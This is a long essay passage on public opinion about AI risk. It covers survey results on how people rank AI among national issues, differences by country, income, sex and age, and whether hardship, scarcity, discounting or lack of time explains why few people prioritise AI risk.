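In Britain, too, many people worry about AI but do not rank it among the most important issues. In June, the Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2026) asked 3,510 adults to select as many important issues as they liked. The cost of living came first with 88%, followed by the National Health Service (NHS) with 78% and the economy with 70%. Crime, immigration, employment, climate change and housing each drew more than half. The average adult must have chosen about five or more of these eight issues, and AI is not among them. Yet in the same survey, 38% said that AI brings more risks than benefits, compared with 13% who said the opposite, and 81% thought AI could affect them by making fake news harder to spot.

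The British figures also confirm how much the format matters. Ipsos' *Inflation concern rises to join immigration as the biggest issue facing Britain* (2026) reports that 17% of Britons mentioned the NHS as a big issue in November, down five points in a month, while immigration and inflation led with 37% each. The NHS figure is 61 points lower than in June, but the formats differed, so the gap doesn't show that concern fell by that much. AI was not among the top five issues, so at most 17% mentioned it.

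Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) provides the widest comparison, covering 107 countries. Between March and October 2025, Gallup asked roughly 1,000 people aged 15 and over in each country to name its most important problem, then sorted the answers into 12 broad categories. The leading categories in the median country were economic issues (23%), work (10%), politics and government (8%), and safety and security (7%). Technology was not among them, so it probably drew no more than 7% in the median country.

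The economy was the most common answer in 71 of the 107 countries, but in the median country fewer than a quarter of people named it. Politics came first in only nine countries, including the United States. Only Taiwan's share naming politics was higher than the US share by a statistically significant margin, according to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026).

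Physical safety was the top concern, ahead of even the economy, in countries with war, violence or severe instability. Nearly all the countries where people were most likely to name safety had been through a major conflict or its aftermath, and safety rarely came first in peaceful countries. Americans' answers about Iran fit this pattern, since most Americans experience that war through the news and fuel prices, not as a threat to their homes.

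People in lower-income countries were more likely to name the economy, but a country's recent growth did not reliably predict the answers. Whether people felt financially secure and could afford housing and other necessities mattered more, which is why affording the basics also ranked high in Ireland, Australia and Canada. Women named economic issues more often than men (35% against 31%), and the gap was wider in poorer countries. More answers about the economy leave fewer for every other problem, including AI. But a poor person who answers "prices" may be as worried about AI as a rich person who answers "politics", and researchers can only find out by asking about AI directly.

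## Are poorer people less worried about AI?

People in poorer countries are more optimistic than people in rich ones about AI's effect on society, but more afraid of losing their own jobs to it. Within the United States, people on low incomes are about as likely as richer people to say they are concerned about AI, and much less likely to expect any good from it. The common claim that poorer people worry less is therefore at most partly true, and it rests mostly on comparisons between countries, which are weak evidence about individuals.

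### Poorer countries are more hopeful

In June 2026 the British research firm Public First released a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Zhang and Johnson, in *AI becomes a top global concern*, report that Nigerians were the most positive about AI's effect on society, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. Americans and Canadians were the most negative, and the French, the British and the Germans came next.

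Two surveys from September 2026, one by Gallup and one by Pew Research Center, each covered 37 countries and found a similar divide. In Gallup's survey, positive feelings about AI outnumbered negative ones in 34 of the countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*), but levels of worry were high in the West (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*). In Pew's survey, concern was especially widespread in high-income countries (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). People there were also more likely than people in middle-income countries to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs (Southern, 2026, *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*).

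Young adults in ten African and South Asian countries also seemed generally more optimistic than their Western peers about what AI could do for their work and social lives, according to a survey described in allAfrica's *What Will AI Do for Us?* (2026).

However, people can be optimistic about AI and still worry about it. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), based on a survey in 32 countries, found that almost equal numbers of people were excited and nervous about AI, and that they were often the same people. In India, which was among the most positive countries in Public First's poll, nervousness rose by 14 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, while excitement rose by 2 points, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review of data on AI. That was the sharpest rise in nervousness in any country that Ipsos surveyed. A Nigerian who expects AI to do more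 good than harm may still worry about it, and a question about the balance of good and harm doesn't measure that worry.

### Fear for one's own job

The divide reverses when pollsters ask people about their own work. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the Gallup International Association, which is separate from the American company Gallup, asked 60,458 adults in 61 countries whether they worried that AI could replace their jobs. The Express Tribune's *AI job fears vary across regions* gives the results as net scores, meaning the share who were worried minus the share who were not. The score was +7 in low-income economies, 0 in middle-income ones and −20 in high-income ones. The Philippines had the highest score (+61), followed by India (+40) and Indonesia (+36). Estonia (−45), Sweden (−44) and Norway (−43) had the lowest.

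These figures are hard to interpret because they include people without paid work. In Pakistan, 13% of respondents worried about AI taking their jobs, 10% were not worried, 52% had no paid work and 26% gave no answer. The newspaper says that "only" 13% were worried, but they were a small majority of those who had a job and an opinion.

People in rich countries can expect AI to destroy jobs and yet feel safe in their own. In a YouGov (2026) survey of 1,099 adult US citizens in spring 2026, 64% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country. Among employed people, 41% expected fewer jobs in their own industry, and 36% were concerned about losing their job or having their hours or pay cut.

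Concern about AI in general follows the same pattern. *What concerns people about AI?*, a study by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, asked 403 Americans in October 2025 how concerned they were about AI's effects on society and on their own lives. 43% were more concerned about society, and only 2.4% were more concerned about themselves. Rich countries will therefore look more worried in surveys that ask about society than in surveys that ask about a person's own job.

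### Why do countries differ?

Zhang and Johnson connect optimism in developing countries with hopes that AI will bring economic growth and wider access to opportunity. Expectations about jobs partly fit this explanation. Stanford HAI reports that more than 60% of people in Nigeria, India and Mexico expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminates, while 67% of Americans and 68% of Canadians expected it to eliminate jobs. But more than 60% of people in Japan and South Korea also expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminates, and neither country is poor.

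The kind of work people do may also matter. Chatbots threaten office work first, and rich countries have more of it, so a farmer in Nigeria has less to fear from them than a paralegal in Toronto. The Philippines fits this explanation, because its large call-centre industry is an obvious target for automation, but Sweden and Estonia don't, since they have many office workers and fear for their jobs the least. Perhaps people consider how much losing a job would hurt them as well as how likely it is. A Swede who loses her job can usually count on unemployment benefits, while a call-centre worker in Manila has much less to fall back on. The Express Tribune likewise reports that financially insecure groups were more likely to see AI as a threat to their work.

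Trust in government explains some cases better than income does. In the 2025 Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, 81% of people in Singapore trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 76% in Indonesia and 31% in the United States. People in both Asian countries were more excited than nervous about AI, although Singapore is one of the richest countries in the world. But people in Japan were hopeful about jobs even though only 32% trusted their government on AI. Trust also does not seem to remove the fear of losing work, because Southeast Asia had the highest regional score in Gallup International's survey (+27). Liking AI could also lead people to trust their government to regulate it, if they see little for a regulator to get wrong.

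Less critical news is also a plausible part of the explanation. Debates in richer countries often focus on job losses, as allAfrica notes, and someone who hears mainly about new opportunities has less reason to worry. But this difference is weak evidence that the news changed people's minds, because journalists also write about what already worries their readers.

Some of the optimism probably comes from who answers the surveys. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries online. More than 80% of the employees surveyed in Nigeria, India and China said they regularly used AI at work, compared with about half in most of Europe and North America. Yet across whole populations, AI use rises with national income. Stanford HAI warns that the Nigerian respondents were disproportionately urban and well educated. The Melbourne researchers found that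 the differences between countries remained after they adjusted for age and education, but an online survey cannot be adjusted to include the views of people who are offline. Among offline people who took a side in the World Risk Poll, slightly more expected harm than benefit.

Online samples can't explain the whole divide, though, because Pew, which interviews people face to face in many poorer countries, found it too. Some people in those countries have never heard of AI, which lowers the share who are concerned without making anyone more hopeful.

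### How combined figures mislead

Even if people in rich countries worry more about AI, richer people within each country may not. Suppose there are two countries of 200 people each, one rich and one poor. In the rich country, 50% of better-off people and 60% of poorer people worry about AI. In the poor country, 20% of better-off people and 30% of poorer people do. Poorer people are more likely to worry in both countries, by 10 percentage points. But better-off people make up 80% of the rich country and 20% of the poor one, so across the two countries combined, 44% of better-off people worry, compared with 36% of poorer people.

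| | Better-off people who worry | Poorer people who worry | Everyone who worries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich country | 80 of 160 (50%) | 24 of 40 (60%) | 104 of 200 (52%) |
| Poor country | 8 of 40 (20%) | 48 of 160 (30%) | 56 of 200 (28%) |
| Both together | 88 of 200 (44%) | 72 of 200 (36%) | 160 of 400 (40%) |

Combining the two countries makes better-off people appear more worried than poorer people, by 44% to 36%, even though poorer people worry more in each country. Most of the better-off people live in the country where everybody worries more, so their combined figure mostly reflects where they live. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. A researcher who has only the last column, with 52% in one country and 28% in the other, could easily draw the same wrong conclusion.

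Real surveys can have this problem. Gallup International's net score for worry about one's own job was +1 among less educated people and −14 among more educated people, but these combined scores can't show how much of the gap is due to schooling. Suppose schooling made no difference, so that both education groups scored +7 in low-income economies and −20 in high-income ones. If 80% of the less educated people lived in the low-income economies and 80% of the more educated people in the high-income ones, the combined scores would be about +2 and −15, almost exactly what the survey found. The real populations are surely less lopsided, and the survey included middle-income countries too, so schooling probably has some effect.

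AI use is linked to more worry across countries but less worry among individual Americans. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful about the future, a pattern Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West". Within the United States, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July, found that 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over the next ten years, compared with 40% of light users and 54% of people who had not used it in the past month. Some non-users may well avoid AI because they dislike it, so these figures don't prove that using it reassures people.

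### Income and schooling within countries

To find out whether poorer people worry less, researchers have to compare people in the same country. YouGov's survey allows this for the United States. Respondents chose every word that described their feelings about advances in AI, and then said what effects they expected AI to have on society and on their own lives. All figures in the table are percentages.

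| Answer | Family income under $50,000 | $50,000 to $100,000 | $100,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 45 | 47 | 51 |
| Scared | 23 | 24 | 22 |
| Hopeful | 19 | 24 | 34 |
| Good effects on society | 24 | 34 | 44 |
| Bad effects on society | 47 | 45 | 37 |
| Good effects on own life | 25 | 33 | 44 |
| Bad effects on own life | 29 | 31 | 24 |

Fear hardly differs between income groups. Richer people were slightly more likely to choose "concerned", but with 411 people in the lowest group and 254 in the highest, chance could produce a gap of up to about 10 percentage points. Richer people also chose more words overall, about 3.0 each compared with 2.6 in the lowest group, so some of the difference may only reflect their tendency to select more options.

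The income groups differ in how hopeful they are. People in the highest group were 20 percentage points more likely than those in the lowest to expect AI to have good effects on society, a gap far too large to be due to chance. The pattern is similar for education. Among college graduates, 42% expected good effects on society and 18% were scared, compared with 25% and 26% of people without a degree. If anything, poorer and less educated Americans are more pessimistic about AI.

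The same seems to hold across countries. Ipsos (2026) describes people with higher incomes as the least nervous about AI, the most positive about it and the most engaged with it. Among workers with high incomes, 70% said AI had saved them time in the past year, compared with 60% of those with middle incomes and 54% of those with low incomes. Fear of losing work was more evenly spread, with more than one in three people at every income level concerned that AI would replace their job within five years. These figures are averages across 32 countries, so they are less reliable than a comparison within one country.

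Travis M. found no clear difference in concern between poorer and richer people. The study measured concern about 16 possible harms on a scale from 0 to 4, and averaged each person's answers into an overall score. The median score was 2.63, between "somewhat" and "moderately" concerned. Household income, social class, education and self-reported knowledge of AI did not predict a person's score. All the traits in the analysis together, including age, sex, religion and politics, accounted for only 8% of the variation in scores.

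A null result from 403 people recruited online is not conclusive, though it makes a large difference between richer and poorer people unlikely. A sample of that size would usually reveal a correlation of about 0.14 or more but could easily miss a weaker one. Income, class and education also overlap heavily, so an analysis that includes all three at once may find no effect for any of them even if being poor matters.

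The study is the most useful evidence on catastrophic AI risk because its 16 harms included superintelligence, armed AI drones and people handing more and more control to AI. People who worried about one harm tended to worry about the others, with an average correlation of 0.48 between any two. These correlations should have been weaker if poor people were anxious about jobs and scams but calm about distant dangers. For most of the individual harms, no demographic trait had a correlation above 0.15 with worry. Fiske similarly found that beliefs about nuclear war differed surprisingly little by income. In YouGov's survey, 45% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, so this fear is common enough for a larger survey to detect a difference by income.

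### Not sure

Poorer Americans do stand out for being unsure more often. In 2025 the Civic Health and Institutions Project, an academic survey covering all 50 states, asked whether the federal government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. The AI Index breaks down the answers by income and education.

| Group | Too far (%) | Not far enough (%) | Not sure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income under $30,000 | 29 | 35 | 37 |
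| Income of $100,000 or more | 29 | 44 | 26 |
| High school or less | 27 | 34 | 38 |
| College degree | 26 | 46 | 28 |

The second column is not enough to conclude that poorer people are less worried about AI. They were no more likely than richer people to fear too much regulation, and about half of the 9-point gap disappears if we leave out everyone who was unsure. Among the rest, 55% of the lowest income group and 60% of the highest said the government would not go far enough.

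YouGov found the same pattern when it asked about AI's effects on people's own lives, with 15% of the lowest income group unsure and 8% of the highest. The share of people who are unsure is a better measure of attention than the share who are concerned. Someone who has never had time to think about AI regulation would probably choose "not sure", but so would someone who has thought carefully and cannot decide. These figures therefore give some support to the idea that poorer people think about AI less, even though they do not worry about it less.

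### Women and men, young and old

Women are more worried than men in nearly every survey that compares them. In the Clearer Thinking study, being a woman and being spiritual were the only traits that clearly predicted concern, though the effect of being a woman was small. In YouGov's survey, 27% of women and 19% of men were scared of AI, while 23% of women and 39% of men expected it to have good effects on society. Gallup International found that women were somewhat more worried than men about losing their jobs to AI, and Ipsos found that men were generally more positive about its benefits.

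Whether older or younger people are more worried depends on the question. In YouGov's survey, 53% of Americans aged 65 and over described themselves as concerned, compared with 39% of those under 30. But in Annenberg's survey, 47% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that young adults' concern has continued to rise, and that the share of all adults who were more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026.

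Some of the difference reflects whether people work. In an earlier Annenberg survey, from February and March, only 8% of people aged 65 and over worried about losing their job or hours to AI, but 73% of that age group were not working. Among those who did work and gave an opinion, about 31% were worried, compared with 33% of workers under 30 and 48% of workers aged 30 to 49, who are more likely to have a mortgage and children.

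Young people outside the United States are less pessimistic about AI. Across the countries Ipsos surveyed, people under 50 were more optimistic than older people about what AI would do for their health, the economy and the job market. Age can also distort comparisons by income, since many people under 30 have low incomes because they have just started work. A pessimistic student and a pessimistic cleaner both count as poor in a table like YouGov's, although only the cleaner is likely to stay poor.

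### What do poorer Americans name instead?

Poorer Americans are about as likely as richer ones to name an economic problem as the country's most important, which suggests that money worries do not leave them without room for other concerns. In Gallup's July survey, 28% of those with incomes below $50,000 named an economic problem, compared with 31% of those with incomes between $50,000 and $100,000 and 27% of those above that. The share naming the cost of living specifically also varied little, at 11%, 14% and 10%.

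Poorer people more often named poverty, hunger and homelessness, which Gallup counts as a non-economic problem. In the lowest income group, 11% named it, compared with 5% of the middle group and 4% of the highest. The gap between the lowest and highest groups is just large enough that it probably isn't due to chance. The two higher groups more often named the government or poor leadership, with 30% of each naming it, compared with 22% of the lowest group.

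At most 39% of the lowest income group named poverty or an economic problem, compared with at most 36% of the middle group and 31% of the highest. These are upper limits because they add the two categories, and one person could name both. So poorer Americans are probably somewhat more occupied with material problems than richer ones. But the question is about the country, and someone who answers "homelessness" may be thinking of people on the street rather than her own rent. At least 61% of the lowest income group named neither poverty nor any problem that Gallup classes as economic.

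## Does hardship make it harder to think about distant dangers?

Hardship probably takes up some mental capacity, but much less than the most famous study of the subject found, and too little to explain why so few people rank AI first. Polls show that poorer Americans are about as concerned about AI as richer ones, but they can't settle the question because they don't measure how often either group thinks about it.

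Hardship could keep a distant danger out of mind in several ways. People may put basic needs such as food and rent before everything else. Money troubles may leave them less attention for other matters. Hardship may make people discount the future so heavily that harm ten years away hardly counts. Some people also have no time to think about distant dangers.

### Needs first

In *A Theory of Human Motivation*, Maslow (1943) argued that human needs come in a rough order, starting with food and other bodily needs, followed by safety, love, esteem and the wish to make full use of one's abilities. In his view, a starving man thinks about food, and other needs take over once he has eaten.

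Maslow's theory doesn't clearly predict that poor people will ignore AI risk, though it is often cited to explain why they do. Maslow ranked safety as a more basic need than friendship or status, and a machine that might kill your family is a threat to safety. The theory therefore implies that someone who believes in the danger and has enough to eat will take it very seriously. It predicts neglect only among people who lack food or shelter today, and most people who struggle with rent in Ohio or Leeds are not in that position. The evidence for Maslow's ranking is also thin. A page about Maslow from Illinois State University says that the theory has been influential for over 70 years but has "very limited empirical support".

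The political scientist Ronald Inglehart applied a similar idea to whole societies. He argued that people who grow up without fear of hunger or war take security for granted and care more about free speech, self-expression and the environment. He called these values postmaterialist. The short survey for measuring them asks people to choose the two most important of four national goals: keeping order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in government and protecting free speech. Those who choose order and prices are classed as materialists, and those who choose the other two as postmaterialists.

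Brechin and Kempton (1994), in *Global Environmentalism*, challenged the view, implied by Inglehart's theory and long held by most experts, that people in poor countries care less about the environment. They pointed to the spread of grassroots environmental groups in developing countries and to international opinion surveys, including the Health of the Planet survey, in which the sociologist Riley Dunlap and colleagues found that people in poor countries were about as concerned about the environment as people in rich ones. The grassroots groups are the stronger evidence, because telling an interviewer that you care about a river requires no sacrifice, while villagers who organise against a polluting factory give up time they could have spent earning money.

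In *Public Support for Environmental Protection*, a study of 43 societies, Inglehart (1995) did not cite Brechin and Kempton but offered an explanation for such findings: people in poor countries worry about the environment because their air and water are dirty, while people in rich countries worry because of their values. Defenders of the theory added that Brechin and Kempton's surveys had not measured postmaterialist values. The World Values Survey of 1990–1993 did, and postmaterialists tended to be more concerned about the environment than materialists in rich and poor countries alike.

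Because the theory proposes two sources of concern, it can explain almost any level of concern in almost any country, which makes it hard to refute by comparing countries. Later data also counted against it. Researchers who had analysed 135 surveys from 80 countries between 1994 and 2008 reported problems at the core of Inglehart's argument in an article for the environmental website Dialogue Earth. They doubted that environmental concern would recover just because economic growth did.

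Opinion on AI fits Inglehart's two sources fairly well. People in low-income economies fear for their own jobs, a direct threat much as dirty water is, while worry in the West is more about society. But Singapore, which is rich and hopeful about AI, doesn't fit. Comparing rich and poor Americans can't test the theory properly, because the theory is about the security people grew up with and the values they formed then, not their current income. A retired teacher on a small pension may well be a postmaterialist. A fair test would include the four goals and a question about catastrophic AI risk in the same survey.

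### Occupied minds

The economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the psychologist Eldar Shafir proposed a different explanation, the scarcity hypothesis. They define scarcity as "having less than you feel you need". A person who is short of money keeps thinking about an unpaid bill, even when she has no decision to make about it, and this uses up attention and self-control that she needs for other things. They call this capacity "bandwidth". They think anyone in the same position would have the same trouble, whereas Maslow suggested that poor people want different things.

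The main evidence comes from *Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function* (Mani, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2013). The researchers first asked 101 shoppers at a New Jersey mall to imagine money problems, such as a car that needed repairs, and to think about what they would do. The shoppers' household incomes started at roughly $20,000 and had a median of about $70,000. The problems involved small sums for half of the shoppers, such as $150 for the car, and large sums for the other half, such as $1,500. While they were thinking, the shoppers took two tests. In one, Raven's matrices, they had to find the missing piece of a pattern, and in the other they had to press keys quickly, often against their first impulse.

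Poorer and richer shoppers did about equally well on the tests when the car repair cost $150. When it cost $1,500, the richer half did as well as before and the poorer half did much worse. The gap did not appear when the researchers used the same numbers in problems unrelated to money, so large numbers alone did not cause it. It did appear when shoppers earned 25 cents for each correct answer, and the poorer ones earned 18% less. It also appeared when shoppers finished dealing with the car before they started the tests.

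In the mall, the researchers had prompted people to worry about money. To study worries that arise naturally, Mani and colleagues tested 464 sugarcane farmers in 54 villages in Tamil Nadu, India, once before the harvest and once after. These farmers get most of their income once a year, after the harvest, so the same person is poor in one month and comparatively rich a few months later. One test asked how many digits there were in a row such as "5 5 5", where the right answer is three but five comes to mind first.

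| | Before harvest | After harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Had pawned belongings in the past 15 days | 78% | 4% |
| Had a loan | 99% | 13% |
| Raven's matrices, correct out of 10 | 4.35 | 5.45 |
| Time on the digit test | 146 seconds | 131 seconds |
| Errors on the digit test | 5.93 | 5.16 |

Mani and colleagues compare the effect of money worries in their mall study to that of losing a full night's sleep, and put the effects they found at about 13 IQ points.

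The researchers also tested several other explanations. Sugar mills stagger the harvest over several months, so the same month fell before harvest for some farmers and after it for others, and the season cannot explain the difference. Hard work in the fields and anxiety about the crop are also unlikely explanations, because 316 of the farmers had already cut their cane at the first interview and were only waiting for payment, and their results were much the same. Practice could have helped the second time, but 100 farmers who first took the tests after harvest did about as well on the patterns, and were about as fast on the digits, as those who were repeating them. In an earlier pilot study, farmers had higher blood pressure before harvest, but adjusting for that and for heart rate did not shrink the effect.

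### Payday and later tests

Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016), in *Poverty and Economic Decision-Making*, looked for the same effect in the United States and did not find it. They randomly assigned 3,821 people with household incomes below $40,000 to take an online survey shortly before or shortly after payday. In the larger of their two studies, the before-payday group's median spending over the past week was a third lower, but both groups did equally well on an online version of the farmers' digit test. The before-payday group was 0.3% faster, whereas the farmers had been about 19% slower before harvest. The study was large enough to detect an effect a tenth the size of the farmers'.

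Carvalho and colleagues used spending to compare the week before payday with the months before a harvest, and found that the gap in spending around payday was, if anything, wider. The people waiting for their pay also seemed more preoccupied with money, so they probably worried without losing mental capacity. Mani and colleagues (2020), in *Scarcity and Cognitive Function around Payday*, disagreed, and argued that even minor changes in cash can have large psychological effects on people with low and irregular incomes.

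O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical audit and review and an assessment of evidentiary value in research*, reran 20 scarcity studies online, mostly chosen at random, each with two and a half times as many people as the original. Four gave a statistically significant result. In their *Correction* (2022), the researchers withdrew one of the other 16 replications because its materials had differed from the original, fixed errors in two more, and acknowledged that two of the 20 original effects had not been significant. Shah, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *A scarcity literature mischaracterized with an empirical audit*, argued that the audit misrepresented the field. The replications mostly tested what happens when people briefly think about lacking something, so they are weak evidence about the effects of years of poverty. But three of the four successful replications concerned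 financial or consumer decisions, and the audit found little evidence that thinking about scarcity affects mental ability.

One of the original experiments came close to testing whether scarcity makes people neglect the future. In 2012 the psychologist Anuj Shah, with Mullainathan and Shafir, had people play a timed quiz and let some of them preview questions from later rounds. The previews helped players with plenty of time but not players with little, who were apparently too absorbed in the current question. When the same researchers repeated the quiz in 2019 with far more players, the previews helped only slightly, and the benefit did not differ significantly between the two groups.

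The best summary of the evidence is *The Impact of Financial Resources on Cognitive Performance* (Szecsi, Kolumban and colleagues, 2025). It covers 14 papers, selected from 38,366 search results, with about 30,000 participants in total. The review included only studies in which real money had changed hands before people took a test, so it excluded the mall study, where the repair bills were imaginary. The average effect was 0.06 standard deviations, or about one point on an IQ test with a standard deviation of 15, and the top of the likely range was less than three points. The data were only 1.35 times as likely if the effect exists as if it does not, which is very weak evidence for an effect.

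The results behind this average vary considerably. Researchers found the harvest effect again in Zambia and Uganda but not in Brazil. In India, workers who received nearly a month's wages early made fewer attentional errors than those still waiting. Taken together, studies of cash grants gave moderate evidence for an effect, and studies around payday gave moderate evidence against one. These results changed with the method of analysis. One possible reason for the difference is that people count on their regular pay before it arrives, so payday brings little relief, while a grant comes as a surprise.

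Poorer people score lower on cognitive tests on average, but this doesn't prove that hardship impairs thinking. Szecsi and colleagues report that De Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Financial scarcity and cognitive performance*, found a gap of 0.29 to 0.58 standard deviations, and that education accounted for about 60% of it. Weaker cognitive performance may also lead to lower income.

### Feeling short of money

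Feeling short of money may matter more for concentration than having a low income. In *Does Scarcity Tax Parents’ Minds?*, Kalil and Koechlin (2026) surveyed 1,932 parents, nearly all mothers, of children in Chicago's public kindergartens. Parents who said they didn't have enough money to last the month reported more trouble concentrating, even compared with parents on the same income. Income made no difference to concentration once the researchers took this feeling into account. The survey can't show which came first, since people who are easily distracted may also find it harder to manage money.

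Polls about AI usually sort people by income, which could miss the effect of money worries altogether. A couple earning $100,000 may still worry about a large mortgage and the cost of day care for two children. Pollsters could identify people with such worries by asking whether their money runs out before the end of the month.

Even if the scarcity hypothesis is right, its prediction about AI is narrow. Worried people should have more trouble following an unfamiliar argument and should return to it less often, but they need not be less alarmed when an interviewer raises the subject. That fits the finding that poorer Americans are more often unsure about AI regulation but no less concerned about AI. Financial hardship might also make people notice some AI risks more, because anything to do with money gets their attention. A warehouse worker behind on his rent could easily miss a news item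 about losing control of AI but remember one about warehouse robots.

However, the hypothesis can explain little of why AI ranks so low overall. An effect of one IQ point is small, and hardly any Americans, financially comfortable or not, name technology as the country's most important problem.

### Shorter horizons

Economists describe how much people care about the future with a discount rate, which works like an interest rate in reverse. At a rate r, avoiding a loss of L dollars in t years is worth L / (1 + r)^t today. Avoiding a loss of $10,000 in ten years is therefore worth 10,000 / 1.05^10, or about $6,140, at 5% a year, and 10,000 / 1.5^10, or about $170, at 50%. The table shows the results for other dates and rates.

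| Discount rate | Loss in 1 year | Loss in 10 years | Loss in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $9,524 | $6,139 | $2,314 |
| 20% | $8,333 | $1,615 | $42 |
| 50% | $6,667 | $173 | 5 cents |

These figures assume the loss is certain. If it had only a one in ten chance, the person with the 50% rate would pay about $17 to avoid it. Such a person would not give much thought to what AI might do in the 2030s.

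Poor people seem to have higher discount rates. Haushofer and Fehr (2014), in *On the psychology of poverty*, reviewed studies from the United States, Ethiopia, India and Vietnam in which poorer households were more likely to choose a smaller sum now over a larger one later. They suggest that poverty causes stress and unhappiness, which make people more short-sighted and less willing to take risks, and that this helps keep them poor.

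The evidence for the first part of this chain is strong. Haushofer and Fehr found 25 studies in which people had become richer or poorer through an experiment or by chance, such as a lottery win or a drought. Eighteen found that less poverty improved psychological well-being or reduced stress, five had mixed results, and two found no effect. When households in Kenya were randomly assigned to receive $400 or $1,500, both groups became happier, but only the larger payment lowered levels of the stress hormone cortisol.

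The link from stress to short-sightedness is weaker, as Haushofer and Fehr acknowledge. In the experiments they cite, people became less patient with money after watching a sad film clip or 15 minutes after swallowing a stress hormone. These experiments tested brief changes in a laboratory, whereas poverty usually lasts for years.

The same theory also predicts an effect that could make poor people more worried about AI. Haushofer and Fehr report that stress and fear make people avoid risks as well as discount the future. People who avoid risks should be especially unwilling to let companies build a machine that might turn out very well or very badly. For a danger that is both distant and uncertain, risk avoidance should increase worry while discounting reduces it, and the theory doesn't predict which effect is stronger.

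A high discount rate may also reflect a lack of affordable credit rather than a lack of foresight. Suppose a street trader owes money at 50% interest a year. Paying back $173 today would reduce what she owes in ten years by about $10,000. It therefore makes sense for her to spend at most $173 today to avoid a $10,000 loss in ten years, even if she clearly foresees the loss. A neighbour who can borrow at 5% would be right to spend up to $6,139. In an experiment, the trader would look reckless and the neighbour prudent, although they might care about the future equally.

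The payday study supports this explanation. Carvalho and colleagues asked people to divide $500 between an earlier payment and a later one that earned interest. When the earlier payment could go out that same day instead of in four weeks, people surveyed before payday moved about $10.60 more into it than people surveyed afterwards. The researchers then tested effort instead of money by offering a choice between a shorter questionnaire soon and a longer one a month later. If waiting for payday made people neglect the future, it should have made them put off the work too, but the two groups chose alike. The difference in the money choices was clear only among people without a credit card, although the gap between them and cardholders could be due to chance.

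Later evidence is mixed. In one of the four experiments that O'Donnell and colleagues successfully replicated, the prospect of a sudden loss of income shortened the period people considered when valuing money. But when Kalil and Koechlin gave parents real choices, such as $72 today or $89 in a month, they found that parents who were impatient about money were no more likely to say that something had kept them from reading to their child. Impatience in one part of life does not necessarily carry over into another. Many people with expensive debts would still do almost anything to protect their children from a danger they believed in. Choosing between two payments is also very different from forming a view on human extinction.

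### No time

Lack of time is the simplest obstacle, and probably an underrated one. Kalil and Koechlin asked parents what had kept them from reading to their child in the past week when they wanted to. On at least one day, 58% had been too tired and 57% had been too busy. If so many parents are sometimes too tired or busy to read to their child, it isn't surprising that few of them read long articles about whether engineers can control advanced AI.

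The survey suggests that better-off parents are short of time too. Parents who could not make ends meet were about 8 percentage points more likely to have been too tired, other things being equal, but parents with higher incomes were, if anything, more likely to have been too busy.

The difference may lie in how flexible people's time is and how much they give up by using it. Suppose it takes two hours a week, or 104 hours a year, to follow the debate about catastrophic AI risk. A nurse who could work those hours for $25 each would give up $2,600, and a consultant who could work them for $150 each would give up $15,600. But the nurse needs the money more. The consultant can also read on the train, listen to a podcast while someone else cleans her house, and perhaps count some of the time as work. The nurse works rotating shifts and looks after her mother on her days off, so her free time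 comes in ten-minute pieces, when she is tired.

Schooling also affects how much effort it takes to follow the debate about AI risk. Much of the debate assumes some knowledge of computer science, so an engineer may understand in ten minutes what takes someone else an evening. That would make better-educated people more likely to follow it even if everyone had the same free time and worries. Because people with less schooling tend to earn less, this effect would be easy to mistake for an effect of poverty.

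### Testing the explanations on AI

Inglehart and his critics argued about the environment, and the researchers who followed Mullainathan and Shafir mostly measured reaction times, choices about money and performance on puzzles. Applying their results to AI is therefore a guess, though researchers could test it.

The explanations predict different results, and a good study to test them would take place in a country such as South Africa, where many people have heard of AI and many run short of money. Researchers would arrange for employers to pay a randomly chosen half of their workers a month's wages early, much as in the Indian study. A few days later, before mentioning AI, interviewers would ask all the workers what had been on their minds that week. The workers would then listen to two short recordings, one about AI and jobs and one about scientists' fear of losing control of AI, and could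 ask to hear more. The next day, interviewers would ask what they remembered, how worried they were and how they would rank AI among other problems.

| Explanation | What early pay should change |
|---|---|
| Needs first | People who had been short of food would rank AI risk higher |
| Occupied minds | People would remember more of the recording about losing control, and think about it more often |
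| Shorter horizons | People would give more weight to harm in ten years, whether to their money or to anything else |
| Lack of credit | People would become more patient about money but otherwise answer as before |
| Lack of time | Nothing, unless people used the money to work fewer hours |

Inglehart's theory needs a different test, because a month's wages can't change how secure someone felt as a child.

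The study would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two equal groups, researchers need about 15.7 / d² people in each. An effect as large as 13 IQ points, or 0.87 standard deviations, would require only 21 people per group. The average effect of 0.06 standard deviations that Szecsi and colleagues found would require about 4,400. The researchers should also give the same early payment to workers who are financially comfortable. If these workers forget the recording about losing control just as quickly as the others, hardship is not the main reason people ignore it.

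## Does worry about one danger leave less for another?

Worry about one danger seems to reduce worry about others only slightly, though it does reduce attention to them. A limit on how much people can worry would be a convenient explanation for AI's low ranking. Unlike the scarcity hypothesis, it would apply to everyone, because anyone can be preoccupied with a war, an election or a sick parent.

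### A limited supply of worry

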